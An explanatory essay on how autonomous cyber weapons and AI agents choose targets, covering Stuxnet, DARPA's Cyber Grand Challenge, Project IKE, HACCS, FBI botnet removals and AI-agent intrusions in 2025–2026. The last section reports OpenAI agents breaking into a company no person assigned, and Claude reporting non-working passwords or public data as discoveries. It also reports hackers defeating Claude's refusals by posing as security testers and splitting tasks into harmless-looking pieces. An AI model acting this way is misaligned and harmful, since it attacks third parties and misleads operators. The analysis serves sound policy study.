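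People need detailed intelligence about a target to write software that does damage only under strict conditions. Symantec reasoned that Stuxnet's makers must have obtained the plant's design documents, perhaps from an insider or through earlier spying software, and then built a copy of the control system for testing. Langner argues that they must also have tested Stuxnet on working centrifuges filled with real uranium gas. According to Albright and colleagues, if Natanz was the target, the makers had information that even the IAEA lacked.

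Such intelligence also goes out of date. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, which would have made the early version useless, according to Langner. If a strict description of the target no longer fits, the weapon usually does nothing, though Langner warns that the mismatch might also have crashed the controller's program. If the description is too loose, the weapon attacks the wrong machines.

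Natanz was easy to describe because hardly anything else looks like it. Most armies, ministries and hacking groups use the same laptops and Windows software as everyone else. If the software cannot tell the enemy's machines from others, the share of its attacks that hit the enemy will match the enemy's share of the machines it can reach. If the enemy owns one in 1,000 of those machines, 999 of every 1,000 machines hit will belong to someone else. Analysts may be able to find a distinguishing detail, such as a particular document or user name, but by then they have often come close to identifying the machines themselves and could give the software a list.

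Industrial equipment isn't always distinctive either. Langner warned in 2013 that power stations and chemical plants use standard products from a handful of suppliers, so the same attack could work on many of them. In 2016, attackers used software called CRASHOVERRIDE, or Industroyer, to black out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Its main component could find the controls for circuit breakers and switch the breakers without human direction. Buchanan and colleagues report that analysts thought the software would be easy to adapt to grids in Europe, the Middle East, Asia and the United States. The attack stayed in Kyiv largely because people had broken into a network there and installed the software, and much less because of how the software identified circuit breakers.

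### Whether the line was crossed long ago

Nayak and colleagues define autonomous cyber weapons as systems that select their own targets and act without a person approving each attack, and they count both Stuxnet and NotPetya as examples. They also score how much control people had over each weapon, from 0 to 1, giving Stuxnet 0.44 and NotPetya 0.23. They call the scores illustrative, so the exact figures mean little. Both weapons score 0.29 on whether anyone could stop them. They differ most, and by equal amounts, on how well the people who released them understood them and how well those people could predict what they would do. On prediction, Stuxnet gets 0.55 and NotPetya 0.15.

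NotPetya supports the argument in Undark better than Stuxnet does. No person seems to have approved an attack on Merck, and quite possibly nobody involved expected one. But NotPetya is a poor example of software choosing its targets, because it attacked almost everything it could get into. Stuxnet was selective and left alone the machinery of nearly everyone it infected, but people had already decided which plant it would attack.

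The argument is therefore right about approval. Since at least 1988, software following fixed rules has attacked computers that no person picked. Vignard's view that machine learning separates autonomous weapons from automated ones would make both Stuxnet and NotPetya automated. That distinction may be useful to engineers, but it makes no difference to the harm done to victims such as Maersk.

Neither case shows software judging what to attack. Stuxnet's makers worked out that breaking centrifuges would slow Iran's nuclear programme, and the code contained only the result of their reasoning. Stuxnet would have attacked the same machines running at the same speeds even if Iran had used them for something harmless. NotPetya could not tell a vaccine manufacturer from a bank, let alone apply distinction, the rule of war that protects civilians and their property. To infer a target from a goal,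 software would have to weigh what attacking each possible victim would contribute to that goal. The published analyses of both weapons describe no code that attempted this.

The history also counts against the idea that automated response is the first step towards weapons that choose their own targets. The Morris Worm, which wasn't defensive, appeared 26 years before Snowden described MonsterMind. Stuxnet came out of a long campaign to sabotage Iran's nuclear work, and NotPetya came from a group that had been attacking Ukrainian companies for months. All three were self-copying software, and the people who released them didn't need to automate a defence first.

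## A hacking contest between machines and the Pentagon's planning software

Worms such as NotPetya follow fixed rules written for one job. In August 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge at a Las Vegas hotel to test whether software could attack and defend programs it had never seen before, and choose between attack and defense as it went along. Seven teams each entered one system. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an online archive of the final, records 96 rounds in a little over nine hours. DARPA (2016) awarded the first prize of $2 million to Mayhem, a system from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure.

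DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) barred teams from helping their machines during the event, under threat of disqualification. The organisers gave every system the same set of programs, all with hidden flaws, and each system had to keep its own copies running. It could replace a copy with a repaired version and attack rivals' copies by sending them an input that proved a flaw existed.

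The security researcher fuzyll (2016) worked out the scoring in *The Only Winning Move*. In each round, a system could earn a maximum of 400 points per program by keeping its own copy working properly, resisting every attack and successfully attacking all the rivals' copies. A system that did nothing would still earn 200 points, or 100 if a rival had found a way to attack that program. Although DARPA described the contest as research into defence, a successful attack could double a system's score on a program.

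### What Mayhem decided and what the organisers had fixed

Mayhem decided when to attack and when to repair. Its co-creator Brumley (2018) explains in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that repaired programs often ran more slowly. If a repair slowed a program by more than about 5%, Mayhem might leave the flawed original in place unless an attack seemed to be under way. It also decided how to divide its computing power, for example by giving more to a program in which it kept finding flaws.

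The organisers had already decided which opponents and programs Mayhem could attack. There were six rivals and, in most rounds, 15 programs, so Mayhem had at most 90 copies to choose from. All of them ran on an isolated network, under an operating system made for the contest. LegitBS (2016), which ran a contest for human hackers later that week, used a similar format in which teams had to name the rival each attack was for.

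The rules also prevented the kind of counterattack that Snowden said MonsterMind would make. DARPA hid the origin of every connection, so the systems had to assess traffic by its contents. A system could detect an attack but could not trace it to its source and hit back.

Mayhem launched its attacks without anyone approving their timing, and it chose its targets from a list that people had drawn up. The worst it could do was break a program that DARPA had written for the contest. The contest showed that software could find a flaw and use it in an attack without help, but it didn't test whether software could work out whose computers to attack.

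### A winner that had stopped working

Mayhem broke down partway through the final. In round 68 it was submitting attacks on a program that had left the game in round 51 (DARPA, 2016). Officials found that its last 300 failed submissions were all for programs no longer in play. They paused the game in round 71 to look for the cause. According to fuzyll, Mayhem was taking too long to receive its data.

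Accounts differ on whether Mayhem recovered. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, reported in 2020 that the other teams refused to let Mayhem's makers restart it, and that it then "sprang back to life and won." But from round 71 to round 94, Mayhem's score in each round exactly matched what fuzyll calculates a system that did nothing would have earned, which suggests that it didn't recover. It won because of the lead it had built up earlier. By fuzyll's count, a system that did nothing throughout the contest would have come third and won $750,000.

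The fault did no harm because the organisers' server checked each submission and rejected attacks on programs no longer in the game. Real networks have no such check. An internet address can pass from one customer to another within hours, so a weapon working from an old list could attack the new customer.

The day after the final, Mayhem entered the human contest, where it narrowly finished last of 15. It had already impressed Edward Cardon, the lieutenant general who led the US Army's cyber forces from 2013 to 2016. He had watched the machines play in Las Vegas and thought of another DARPA programme, Plan X. If the two came together, he told the Center for Public Integrity, "this is how you would conduct operations."

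### From Plan X to Project IKE

DARPA had announced Plan X in 2012 as a way to plan and run cyber operations, which until then had relied on whiteboards and handwritten slips of paper. According to the part of the announcement published by the Computing Community Consortium, software would turn a commander's plan into a script and run it "through a human-on-the-loop interface", much as an autopilot flies an aircraft. It would also "provably quantify" the damage each plan might do.

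DARPA ruled out funding research into software flaws or the making of cyber weapons under the programme from the start (*Cyber experts engage on DARPA's Plan X*, 2012). A Washington Post article that year mentioned attacks at the speed of light, and when asked who would command them, DARPA answered that "there will always be senior level approval to employ cyber capabilities." That answer is compatible with the autopilot, because a senior officer could approve a mission while software carried out the individual steps, with a person watching.

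In its early years, Plan X focused mostly on displays, and its developers tried holograms. In 2015 Cardon urged the programme's manager to have the software help decide which attacks might work and when to use them. The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, which turns research into usable weapons and tools, later took over the programme and renamed it Project IKE. The Center for Public Integrity dates the handover to December 2018, while C4ISRNET, a defence technology news site, dates it to July 2019, when the contractor Two Six Labs received a $95 million award. The Pentagon budgeted $27 million for IKE in 2020 and asked for $30.6 million for 2021.

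The new managers told Two Six Labs to use machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data and makes predictions from them. According to the Center for Public Integrity, IKE would give commanders two figures for each proposed attack: the percentage chance of success and the risk of collateral damage, such as wrecking a civilian network connected to the target. Its developers also looked at having it gather information from different sources to build a clearer picture of possible targets.

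In 2020 commanders did not yet let IKE proceed with an attack on its own, but several people told the Center for Public Integrity that it could soon perform many of its functions without them. Jeff Karrels, who ran the division of Two Six Labs that built much of the system, said, "We are danger close on all of that becoming a reality." His comment also referred to HACCS, a DARPA programme for shutting down networks of hijacked computers, which might one day connect to IKE.

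Karrels was describing his own company's product, and the Pentagon's testers had seen more modest results. DOT&E's *FY19 Cybersecurity*, a report from the office that tests American weapons, describes trials of IKE during military exercises in 2019. The software showed promise as a way for commanders to follow what their teams were doing, but people had to enter large amounts of the data by hand. According to the report, the testers were still identifying what data they would need to build tools that predict the effects of offensive cyber operations, so it is doubtful that IKE's damage estimates were based on much data at the time.

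### What became of IKE

In April 2021 IKE moved to Joint Cyber Command and Control, a programme the Air Force managed for Cyber Command, where it became the starting point for a larger system. Karrels told C4ISRNET that thousands of people had used it. He described using machine learning to recommend what a commander or team should do next as something for the future. The developer, later named Two Six Technologies (2022), says in a leaflet that American cyber forces were using IKE in operations, and calls it a tool for planning and carrying them out.

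The latest official assessment, DOT&E's *Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture (JCWA)*, part of an annual report from March 2026, covers the larger system and does not mention IKE by name. It reports that Joint Cyber Command and Control had begun tests of its usefulness in operations. Nobody had yet run an operational test of all of Cyber Command's connected systems together, and there was too little data for even a preliminary judgement of how well they worked. Cyber Command has still asked for more money for AI tools in both offensive and defensive missions, according to Jamison (2026) in *CYBERCOM Seeks Funding Increase for AI-Driven Operations*.

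There is no public evidence that IKE or its successor has ever launched an attack without a person's approval. In the available descriptions, the system tracks teams, maps networks and advises commanders.

### When a score becomes a decision

Advice can turn into a decision without any change to the software. At first, an officer reads the two figures for each proposed attack and chooses. Later, to save time, a commander might let any operation above a certain score go ahead without review. From then on, the threshold determines which targets the software attacks.

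Suppose the country with the port is considering two servers that the foreign group uses. One is a rented machine at a commercial hosting firm, which also holds a clinic's appointment records. The other is inside a military base. The same attack would work 90% of the time on either server if that server is set up as analysts believe, and 5% of the time if it isn't. Analysts are 99% sure how the hosting firm's server is set up, because it faces the internet and they have scanned it many times. They are only 60% sure about the military one.

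The chance of success for the hosting firm's server is 0.99 × 90% + 0.01 × 5%, or about 89%. For the military server it is 0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 5%, or 56%. The software ranks the targets by multiplying each one's chance of success by its importance on a scale of ten.

| Invented scores | Chance of success | Importance | Ranking score | Estimated risk of collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting firm's server, shared with a clinic | 89% | 6 | 5.3 | 8% |
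| Server in a military base | 56% | 9 | 5.0 | 15% |

The software ranks the server with the clinic's records above the military server, even though the military one matters more. The server with the clinic's records also has a lower estimated risk of collateral damage, because the software has a record of what is connected to it and assigns a cautious 15% to the unfamiliar military network. If the commander's rule is to attack when success is at least 80% likely and the risk of collateral damage is below 10%, the software attacks the server shared with the clinic and leaves the military one alone.

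The ranking largely reflects how much the analysts know. If they confirmed how the military server was set up, its score would rise to 8.1 without any change to the server. Civilian machines are often easier to study than military ones because they are more likely to be reachable from the open internet, so a system that gives higher scores to better-understood targets may favour those with civilian connections.

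Who drew up the list matters a great deal. If an officer had already approved both servers as targets, the rule would decide only which one to attack and when, making this an automated launch against named targets. If the software had compiled the list itself from a description of the group's equipment, no person would have approved either server, and the commander who chose the 80% figure might never have heard of the hosting firm or the clinic.

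Keeping an officer in the loop helps only if the officer can question the score. Someone who sees "89%" and "56%" without the reasons will probably approve the first. To choose better, the officer would need to know about the clinic and that most of the gap comes from missing information.

### Why a success estimate can be wrong

Predictions from software that learns from past operations depend on the next network resembling the earlier ones. If 76 of 80 past attacks on poorly maintained networks succeeded, and six of 20 on well-defended ones, the overall success rate would be 82%, but the estimate for another well-defended network should be about 30%. The software can make that correction only if it has information about how good the defences are, which attackers often cannot tell until they are inside.

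The record of real operations is also short. Cardon told the Center for Public Integrity that the Obama administration approved only a handful of offensive cyber operations. Those were presumably among the more promising proposals, so it is hard to infer from them how the rejected ones would have gone. Buchanan and colleagues list the need for relevant data and vulnerability to deliberate deception among machine learning's main limitations in cyber operations. The Pentagon's testers warned in 2019 that, without good security, an adversary might put false reports into the displays that IKE showed commanders.

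A threshold makes errors worse because it favours targets whose chances the software has overestimated. Suppose there are 200 possible targets, each with a true success chance of 60%, and the software's estimates are typically off by 15 percentage points in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 18 targets will score above 80%. Under the commander's rule, attacks on all 18 will go ahead, though each has only a 60% chance of success.

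Exercises could supply more data, but they also have limits. According to DOT&E's *FY20 Cybersecurity*, tests of offensive cyber tools were not realistic, routine or rigorous enough to assure commanders that the tools would work as designed. The testers lacked intelligence about the targets and their defences, and they expected AI to soon require entirely new methods of assessment. Nextgov's 2016 article on autonomous cyber weapons, *The Most Militarily Decisive Use of Autonomy You Won't See*, reported that most war games left out contests between autonomous systems.

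### Why side effects are even harder to predict

To estimate collateral damage, the software needs information about what depends on the target. A scan can show which machines exchange data with a server this week, but it may miss a backup that runs once a month, or a clinic that uses the server only when its own system fails. Even a complete map of the connections would not show what happens when one breaks, since one office may switch to paper for a day while another has to cancel operations.

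DARPA's 2012 promise to prove how much damage a plan could do was therefore very ambitious. A mathematical proof about software applies only to the model it is based on. If the model leaves out the clinic, the proof can be correct even though the plan would cause the clinic to lose its records.

The best check is to attack a faithful copy of the network first, as Stuxnet's makers probably did with the control system at Natanz. That took detailed knowledge of one plant, so it isn't practical for a system meant to compare hundreds of possible targets. Military exercises produce little data about how damage spreads, even on friendly networks, because planners are understandably reluctant to allow realistic attacks that degrade the networks they are using.

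### Whether a doubtful number is better than a guess

Ben Buchanan, the scholar who led the study of automated attacks, told the Center for Public Integrity that machine learning systems often produce numbers and that "those numbers aren't always right." He thought people would be tempted to treat a figure as rigorous because it came from a computer. The danger is greatest for estimates of collateral damage, where "8%" looks just as precise whether it comes from a thorough survey of the hosting firm or from a record a year out of date.

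Cardon argued that the software replaced guesswork. When he asked for permission to attack, he usually had to present a mixture of unknowns and maybes, and the answer was often no. He told the Center for Public Integrity that IKE sorted the risks in a way that gave him "a pretty good level of confidence." An officer's hunch may be as wrong as a computer's estimate, and is harder to examine. A written figure also lets people compare predictions with results and correct the software.

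That is a good argument for using scores as advice, but checking them takes far more operations than Cardon's handful. Suppose the software predicts a 90% success rate and the true rate is 80%. Over 20 operations, the chance of at least 18 successes is about one in five, and that result would make the prediction look right. Side effects are even harder to check, because the attackers may never learn about the clinic.

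Cardon himself saw a limitation in the software. "The machine is perfectly happy to sacrifice hands to win," he said, meaning it would let American troops die for a slight advantage. Designers can add a penalty for deaths, but somebody has to decide its size, and the software can apply it only to deaths it predicts.

A commander could reduce the risk by using the threshold only to reject operations, so that an officer still has to approve any attack that passes it. If the software wrongly gives the clinic's server a high score, the officer has a chance to ask what else is on the machine before approving the attack. A military server that wrongly gets a low score stays untouched, and an analyst can look at it again.

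## Software that disinfects other people's computers

HACCS, the DARPA programme that might one day have connected to Project IKE, had a defensive purpose, but its software had to search for targets to achieve it. DARPA intended it to counter botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, routers and household gadgets that criminals and governments use to attack others. One botnet, Mirai, had knocked out internet services along the US east coast in October 2016.

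DARPA's *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems (HACCS)* (2017), the call for bids, explains that most hijacked devices belong to neutral third parties, in what the agency calls "gray space". Better security on the Pentagon's own networks could not stop attacks from those devices, and existing ways of removing infections took too long. DARPA therefore asked for a method that would work even if the owners did not know about the infection and did not help remove it.

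An earlier attempt, the 2003 worm Welchia, removed another worm from Windows computers but clogged networks as it spread. In *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS)*, the programme's manager, Keromytis (2017), listed Welchia among examples of an approach that was feasible in principle but "unreliable and unsafe".

### How the software would reach an infected device

DARPA divided the work among several groups of researchers. Some would build tools to watch internet traffic for signs of a botnet, then identify the devices on each affected network and the software they ran. Others would turn public descriptions of software flaws into ways of entering those networks without disturbing them. The rest of the research concerned the program that would enter the network, which DARPA called an autonomous agent. It would move from device to device until it reached the infected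 one, then disable the malicious software, even in a network that nobody had mapped. Keromytis suggested that agents might learn to do this from human operators in military exercises.

These are described targets, because people would describe the botnet's software and the agents would look for devices that matched the description. HACCS could have selected a device that had never sent the defender any traffic, unlike a program that counterattacks a traced target.

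The agents might also have entered healthy devices to reach infected ones on the same network. If an agent could not get into an infected device, it could look for a position elsewhere on the network from which to block the botnet's traffic. DARPA was interested in using household gadgets and other small devices for this.

DARPA planned to restrain the agents with "rules of operation" covering which networks were off limits, how far an agent could move and when it had to stop. An agent that found no botnet was supposed to shut itself down. At a meeting for bidders in July 2017, someone asked whether the neutral networks included critical infrastructure such as the electrical grid. Keromytis's slides record that they did, and that the rules of operation would determine whether and how to act there. Another bidder asked how the owner of a "target" network differed from the owner of a "gray"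 one. DARPA replied that there was "no meaningful difference" for the programme's purposes.

### What DARPA hoped to achieve

The programme had three phases of 16 months each, with goals that rose steeply.

| Goal | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's internet addresses examined | 5% | 25% | 80% |
| Accuracy in detecting botnets and identifying devices | 80% | 90% | 95% |
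| Ways of entering through known flaws | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Simulated network layouts in which to show agents working | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of the agents' code verified | 30% | 75% | 95% |

The goals don't define "accuracy", and the definition matters a great deal at this scale. If 95% of the networks the software flagged contained a botnet, one in 20 of the networks it entered would be clean. But suppose the software correctly classified 95% of infected networks and 95% of clean ones, and one network in 100 was infected. Out of 1,000,000 networks, it would flag 9,500 infected ones and 49,500 clean ones, so about 84% of the networks it entered would have no botnet. An agent that found no botnet and shut itself down would still have broken into the network, even if it did no damage.

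Verifying the code would not solve this problem, because an agent that correctly implements a rule against entering hospital networks could still enter one that detection tools had misidentified as an office network.

There seem to be no public results to compare with these goals. DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $15.2 million for HACCS in 2018, $19 million in 2019 and a request for $22.5 million in 2020. The agent tests it describes were to take place in artificial or contained environments. The contractors included Systems Technology and Research ($8.7 million) and Arizona State University ($7.5 million). Their work was due to end by April 2022, according to ExecutiveBiz.

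Two Six Labs, the main contractor for Project IKE, also worked on HACCS. In 2020 the company told the Center for Public Integrity that the big question was whether Cyber Command would use the software. The Center called the technology largely unproven and warned that it might accidentally damage critical networks. DARPA's web page for the programme, *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems*, now says only that the programme is complete. There is no public evidence that HACCS agents ever entered a real botnet, and DARPA's plan did not settle whether a person would have to approve each entry.

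### Removing malware with a judge's permission

The FBI has been entering other people's machines to remove malicious software, with warrants from American judges. The US Constitution requires a warrant to describe the place to be searched in detail. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* explains that judges can ordinarily authorise searches only in their own district, which is a problem when investigators don't know where thousands of infected routers are. The Justice Department proposed changing this rule in 2013, and since the change took effect in 2016, one judge has been able to authorise remote searches of damaged computers in five or more districts.

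In April 2021 the FBI sought permission under this rule to search certain Microsoft email servers and uninstall web shells, small programs that hackers had left there to get back in. The Justice Department (2021) published the application. Later operations covered other kinds of machines.

| Operation | Machines covered | What the government did | Number cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV Botnet, December 2023 | US routers infected with one family of malware | Removed it and took steps to prevent reinfection | Hundreds |
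| PlugX, August 2024 to January 2025 | US computers infected with PlugX | Deleted it | 4,258 |
| Operation Masquerade, announced April 2026 | US routers altered by Russian military intelligence | Collected evidence, reset settings and closed the way in | No official figure |
| Gootloader, announced November 2026 | Infected servers, including some that hosted websites | Removed the malware | More than 100 |

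The KV Botnet figure comes from the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking*. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used the routers to hide where its attacks came from. The PlugX count is from Audacy's *Feds run operation to remotely remove malware from more than 4,000 computers*.

iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* reports that the FBI changed thousands of routers in Masquerade. The Justice Department uses "thousands" only for the routers that the Russians compromised worldwide, and says the American ones were in more than 23 states. The number the FBI changed is therefore uncertain.

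The Gootloader malware had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) describes removing it from servers, while the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, worked with internet providers to find infected systems and help their owners.

### Who decided which machines to enter

In these cases, investigators described the machines and a judge approved the description. Some descriptions are more specific than others. The 2021 application covered particular email servers identified in an attachment, which is close to a list of named targets. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* refers to "specified routers" infected with the KV Botnet malware.

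The PlugX case is the clearest example of a described target. In its *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, the Justice Department requested a warrant to search and seize "computers in the United States infected with PlugX malware". Like the developers of McFarland's database weapon, a judge who approves that description may not know how many computers will match it or whose they are. The FBI had thousands of computers to clean, so it presumably used software to identify the ones that matched, although the public statements say little about how much of the work was automatic.

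The warrants were narrower in other ways. The FBI needed nine of them for PlugX in about five months, so it had to go back to a judge every two or three weeks. The KV Botnet investigation concerned a specific crime, damage to a protected computer, and another Justice Department affidavit set out the evidence for it. A warrant to delete PlugX also did not allow the FBI to disable anything else it found on the computer.

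HACCS would have left much more to software than the FBI did. The FBI could prepare one set of commands for one family of malware, but a HACCS agent would have had to navigate unfamiliar networks on its own, using any of up to 1,000 ways to get in.

### What can go wrong on a bystander's device

The best account of testing concerns Masquerade. Russian military intelligence had changed the settings that determine where a router looks up internet addresses, so that some users reached fake versions of sites such as Outlook's webmail and gave away their passwords. The FBI's commands restored the lookup settings supplied by the owner's internet provider. The Justice Department says the government first tested the commands extensively on the affected TP-Link hardware and its built-in software, with help from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. It also says the operation did not affect the routers' normal functions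 or collect the content of users' communications. Owners could undo the changes with a factory reset or through the router's settings page.

That is a sensible test, and it was feasible because the FBI knew which models it would encounter. But outsiders have little beyond the Justice Department's word that nothing went wrong. Even reversible changes can cause trouble. In an earlier operation against a botnet called Moobot, the FBI deleted malicious files and blocked remote management of the routers, according to the department. A small business whose technician managed its router from another city would have lost that access until someone restored it.

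Ko warns that systems running critical infrastructure have complex dependencies and that operators often cannot stop them for repairs. Nobody should abruptly shut down the software in a nuclear power plant, for example. HACCS also blurs Ko's distinction between self-repair and hacking back, because its agents would have repaired other people's systems by breaking into them.

Even a small failure rate matters at the scale DARPA had in mind. If a clean-up broke one device in every 1,000, it would break about four of the 4,258 computers in the PlugX operation, but 3,000 in a botnet of three million devices. DARPA asked researchers to minimise side effects and measure any they could not avoid, but the devices' owners never agreed to take the remaining risk.

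### Whether warrants contain the search or make it routine

These operations are good evidence that the law can limit searches by software. An investigator had to swear to the facts, a judge could refuse, and the public could later read many of the court papers. In the PlugX case, investigators also had to renew their permission. An order to remove a specific program from infected computers in one country is much easier to check than an order to stop a foreign group by whatever means work.

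The owners have no say beforehand, though. The KV Botnet and PlugX warrant applications were under seal, so nobody could argue on the owners' behalf that the commands might break something. The FBI arranged to notify PlugX victims through their internet providers, but only after it had accessed their computers.

Entering strangers' machines also appears to be becoming routine. In 2021 the FBI asked to uninstall web shells. By 2026 it was changing settings on home routers and collecting evidence from them. Brett Leatherman of the FBI's Cyber Division defended Masquerade by saying "sounding the alarm wasn't enough." That may well be true, but the same reasoning would justify entering almost any device whose owner ignores warnings. When the Justice Department announced the Gootloader operation, an official described it as advancing the president's cyber strategy "once again".

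Authorities sometimes leave the final clean-up to others. In 2022 the Justice Department removed malware called Cyclops Blink from the devices that controlled a botnet, and told the owners of infected devices that they still needed to act. In August 2026 police and the security company CrowdStrike dismantled Sality, a botnet that had infected more than 11 million devices over 23 years. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, reports that CrowdStrike tricked the network into cutting its operator off from the infected machines. Shadowserver then worked with internet providers to identify the devices and help clean them. This approach may leave computers infected for months, but it interferes less with each machine.

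The FBI's record supports both readings, but it is stronger evidence that entry has become routine than that software has taken over the choice of targets. In each case, people had already identified the malware and decided what to do about it. The FBI's operations also differ from HACCS in jurisdiction. The FBI's warrants covered machines in the United States, while Keromytis told bidders that most botnet devices were outside American jurisdiction. A US warrant cannot make it lawful under another country's law to enter a router there. When a bidder asked whether HACCS meant that defenders would need permission for offensive operations, the answer in Keromytis's slides was that the legal framework was "outside the technical scope of the effort".

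HACCS would also be fairly easy to repurpose. DARPA separated the research on finding, entering and moving through networks from the "actual neutralization effects", which it assigned to the contractor that would assemble the system. An agency with authority to attack could keep much of that research, replace the description of a botnet with a description of an enemy's computers, and add a more damaging effect. That would take a deliberate decision, as creating HACCS did. DARPA commissioned HACCS as a new programme with its own budget, and its documents do not suggest that the programme grew out of software for blocking attacks.

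## AI agents in 2025 and 2026: assigned targets and a target nobody assigned

HACCS agents may never have entered a real botnet, but AI agents built on commercial companies' models have since broken into real networks. The two cases that are by far the best documented differ in how the agents got their targets. In 2025, hackers gave their agents about 30 organisations to spy on. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into a company that no person had told them to attack.

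In both cases the agents sought to collect information rather than cause damage, so neither case strictly involved a cyber weapon. But agents choose targets in much the same way for either purpose, and an agent that can copy a database can often delete it too.

To choose a target well, software needs the skill to break in, but it also has to work out which organisation or machine would serve its goal. It then has to judge whether it may attack that target, which depends on who owns it, who relies on it and what the people in charge have permitted. Most tests of AI agents' hacking measure only the skill to break in.

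### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, found hackers using Claude to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the hackers got into a handful of them.

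The hackers connected standard security programs, most of them freely available, to Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude run commands and write software. A person began each operation by entering a target. The hackers' system then split the work into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude.

| Stage | Work the AI did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an organisation | Very little | Which organisation to attack |
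| Exploring its network | Mapped the network and picked out valuable systems, such as databases | Nothing further |
| Breaking in | Found a flaw, then wrote and tested a way to use it | Whether to go ahead |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and worked out which systems they opened | Whether to use them, at least on sensitive systems |
| Taking information | Searched databases and sorted the contents by value | What to take and keep |

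People named every organisation, but the software chose most of the machines inside them. Anthropic calls this "self-directed targeting based on discovered infrastructure." In the port example, an officer would name the foreign group's network and an agent would decide which of its servers to enter. The agent would still be choosing targets, but within much narrower limits than if it chose the organisation.

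Some of the human approvals came late. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, a person reviewed the results only after the agent had created a backdoor account and downloaded the data. The person could still decide what the group would keep. If the agent's task had been to erase the database, the review would have come too late to prevent it.

### Doubts about the 80 to 90% figure

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Outside security researchers questioned the estimate when the report came out, partly because Anthropic published no internet addresses, code samples or other traces that defenders could check. The report also names no victims and does not explain how Anthropic measured the work.

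Anthropic's main evidence is speed. At its busiest, the system made thousands of requests, often several a second, which is too fast for a person typing commands. This shows that software was carrying out the steps, but a simple script can also work that fast. The descriptions of Claude finding flaws and sorting stolen data are better evidence that the AI was making decisions, although they come from Anthropic alone.

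Two examples in the report include timings. In one, the AI worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, the AI worked for 2 to 6 hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes. People therefore accounted for roughly 1% to 14% of the time, which roughly fits Anthropic's estimate. But time is a poor measure of control, because someone who spends two minutes approving a break-in has still decided that it will happen.

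### A model that believed its operators

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, so the hackers lied to it. They claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also gave each copy of Claude a task that looked harmless by itself.

The lie worked because the same commands can be a crime or a paid security test, depending on whether the network's owner has agreed. An agent inside the network may find nothing that shows whether the owner has. Claude's judgement about what it could attack was therefore only as reliable as what its operators told it. A military agent would have a similar weakness. To tell whether a server belonged to an army or a clinic, it would have to rely on intelligence from its operators, or on files that an enemy could have planted.

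Anthropic says that Claude also sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, or presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check its results, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In spying, such mistakes mostly waste time, but an agent with permission to disable whatever it identified as an enemy server could disable the wrong one before anybody checked.

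The hackers depended on a company that could cut them off, a safeguard that worms lack. Anthropic banned their accounts over ten days as it found them. A military that ran a model on its own computers would have no supplier watching it.

### How far the skill barrier has fallen

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds imitation company networks for agents to attack. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, became the first to complete one called The Last Ones, which imitates a small and weakly defended network. It completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps.

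AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December, two OpenAI models had solved a much harder network, Zero Energy, which imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building the network and expected it to remain unsolved for some time. They followed good security practice and did not deliberately plant a way in, so the models had to find their own.

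GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical problem stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

These results are impressive despite the small number of runs. A model with a true success rate of 78% would get 12 out of 12 only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably higher.

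The conditions helped the models, however. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Five hours is long enough for an alert team to notice an intruder and disconnect the machines it is using, but many organisations have nobody watching at night. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped design the test, told organisations to reassess their resilience.

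These models can still fail to hack real software. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking skills, describes its tests on real software and hardware in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges that Irregular rated easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category. The model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the ratings are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for an AI.

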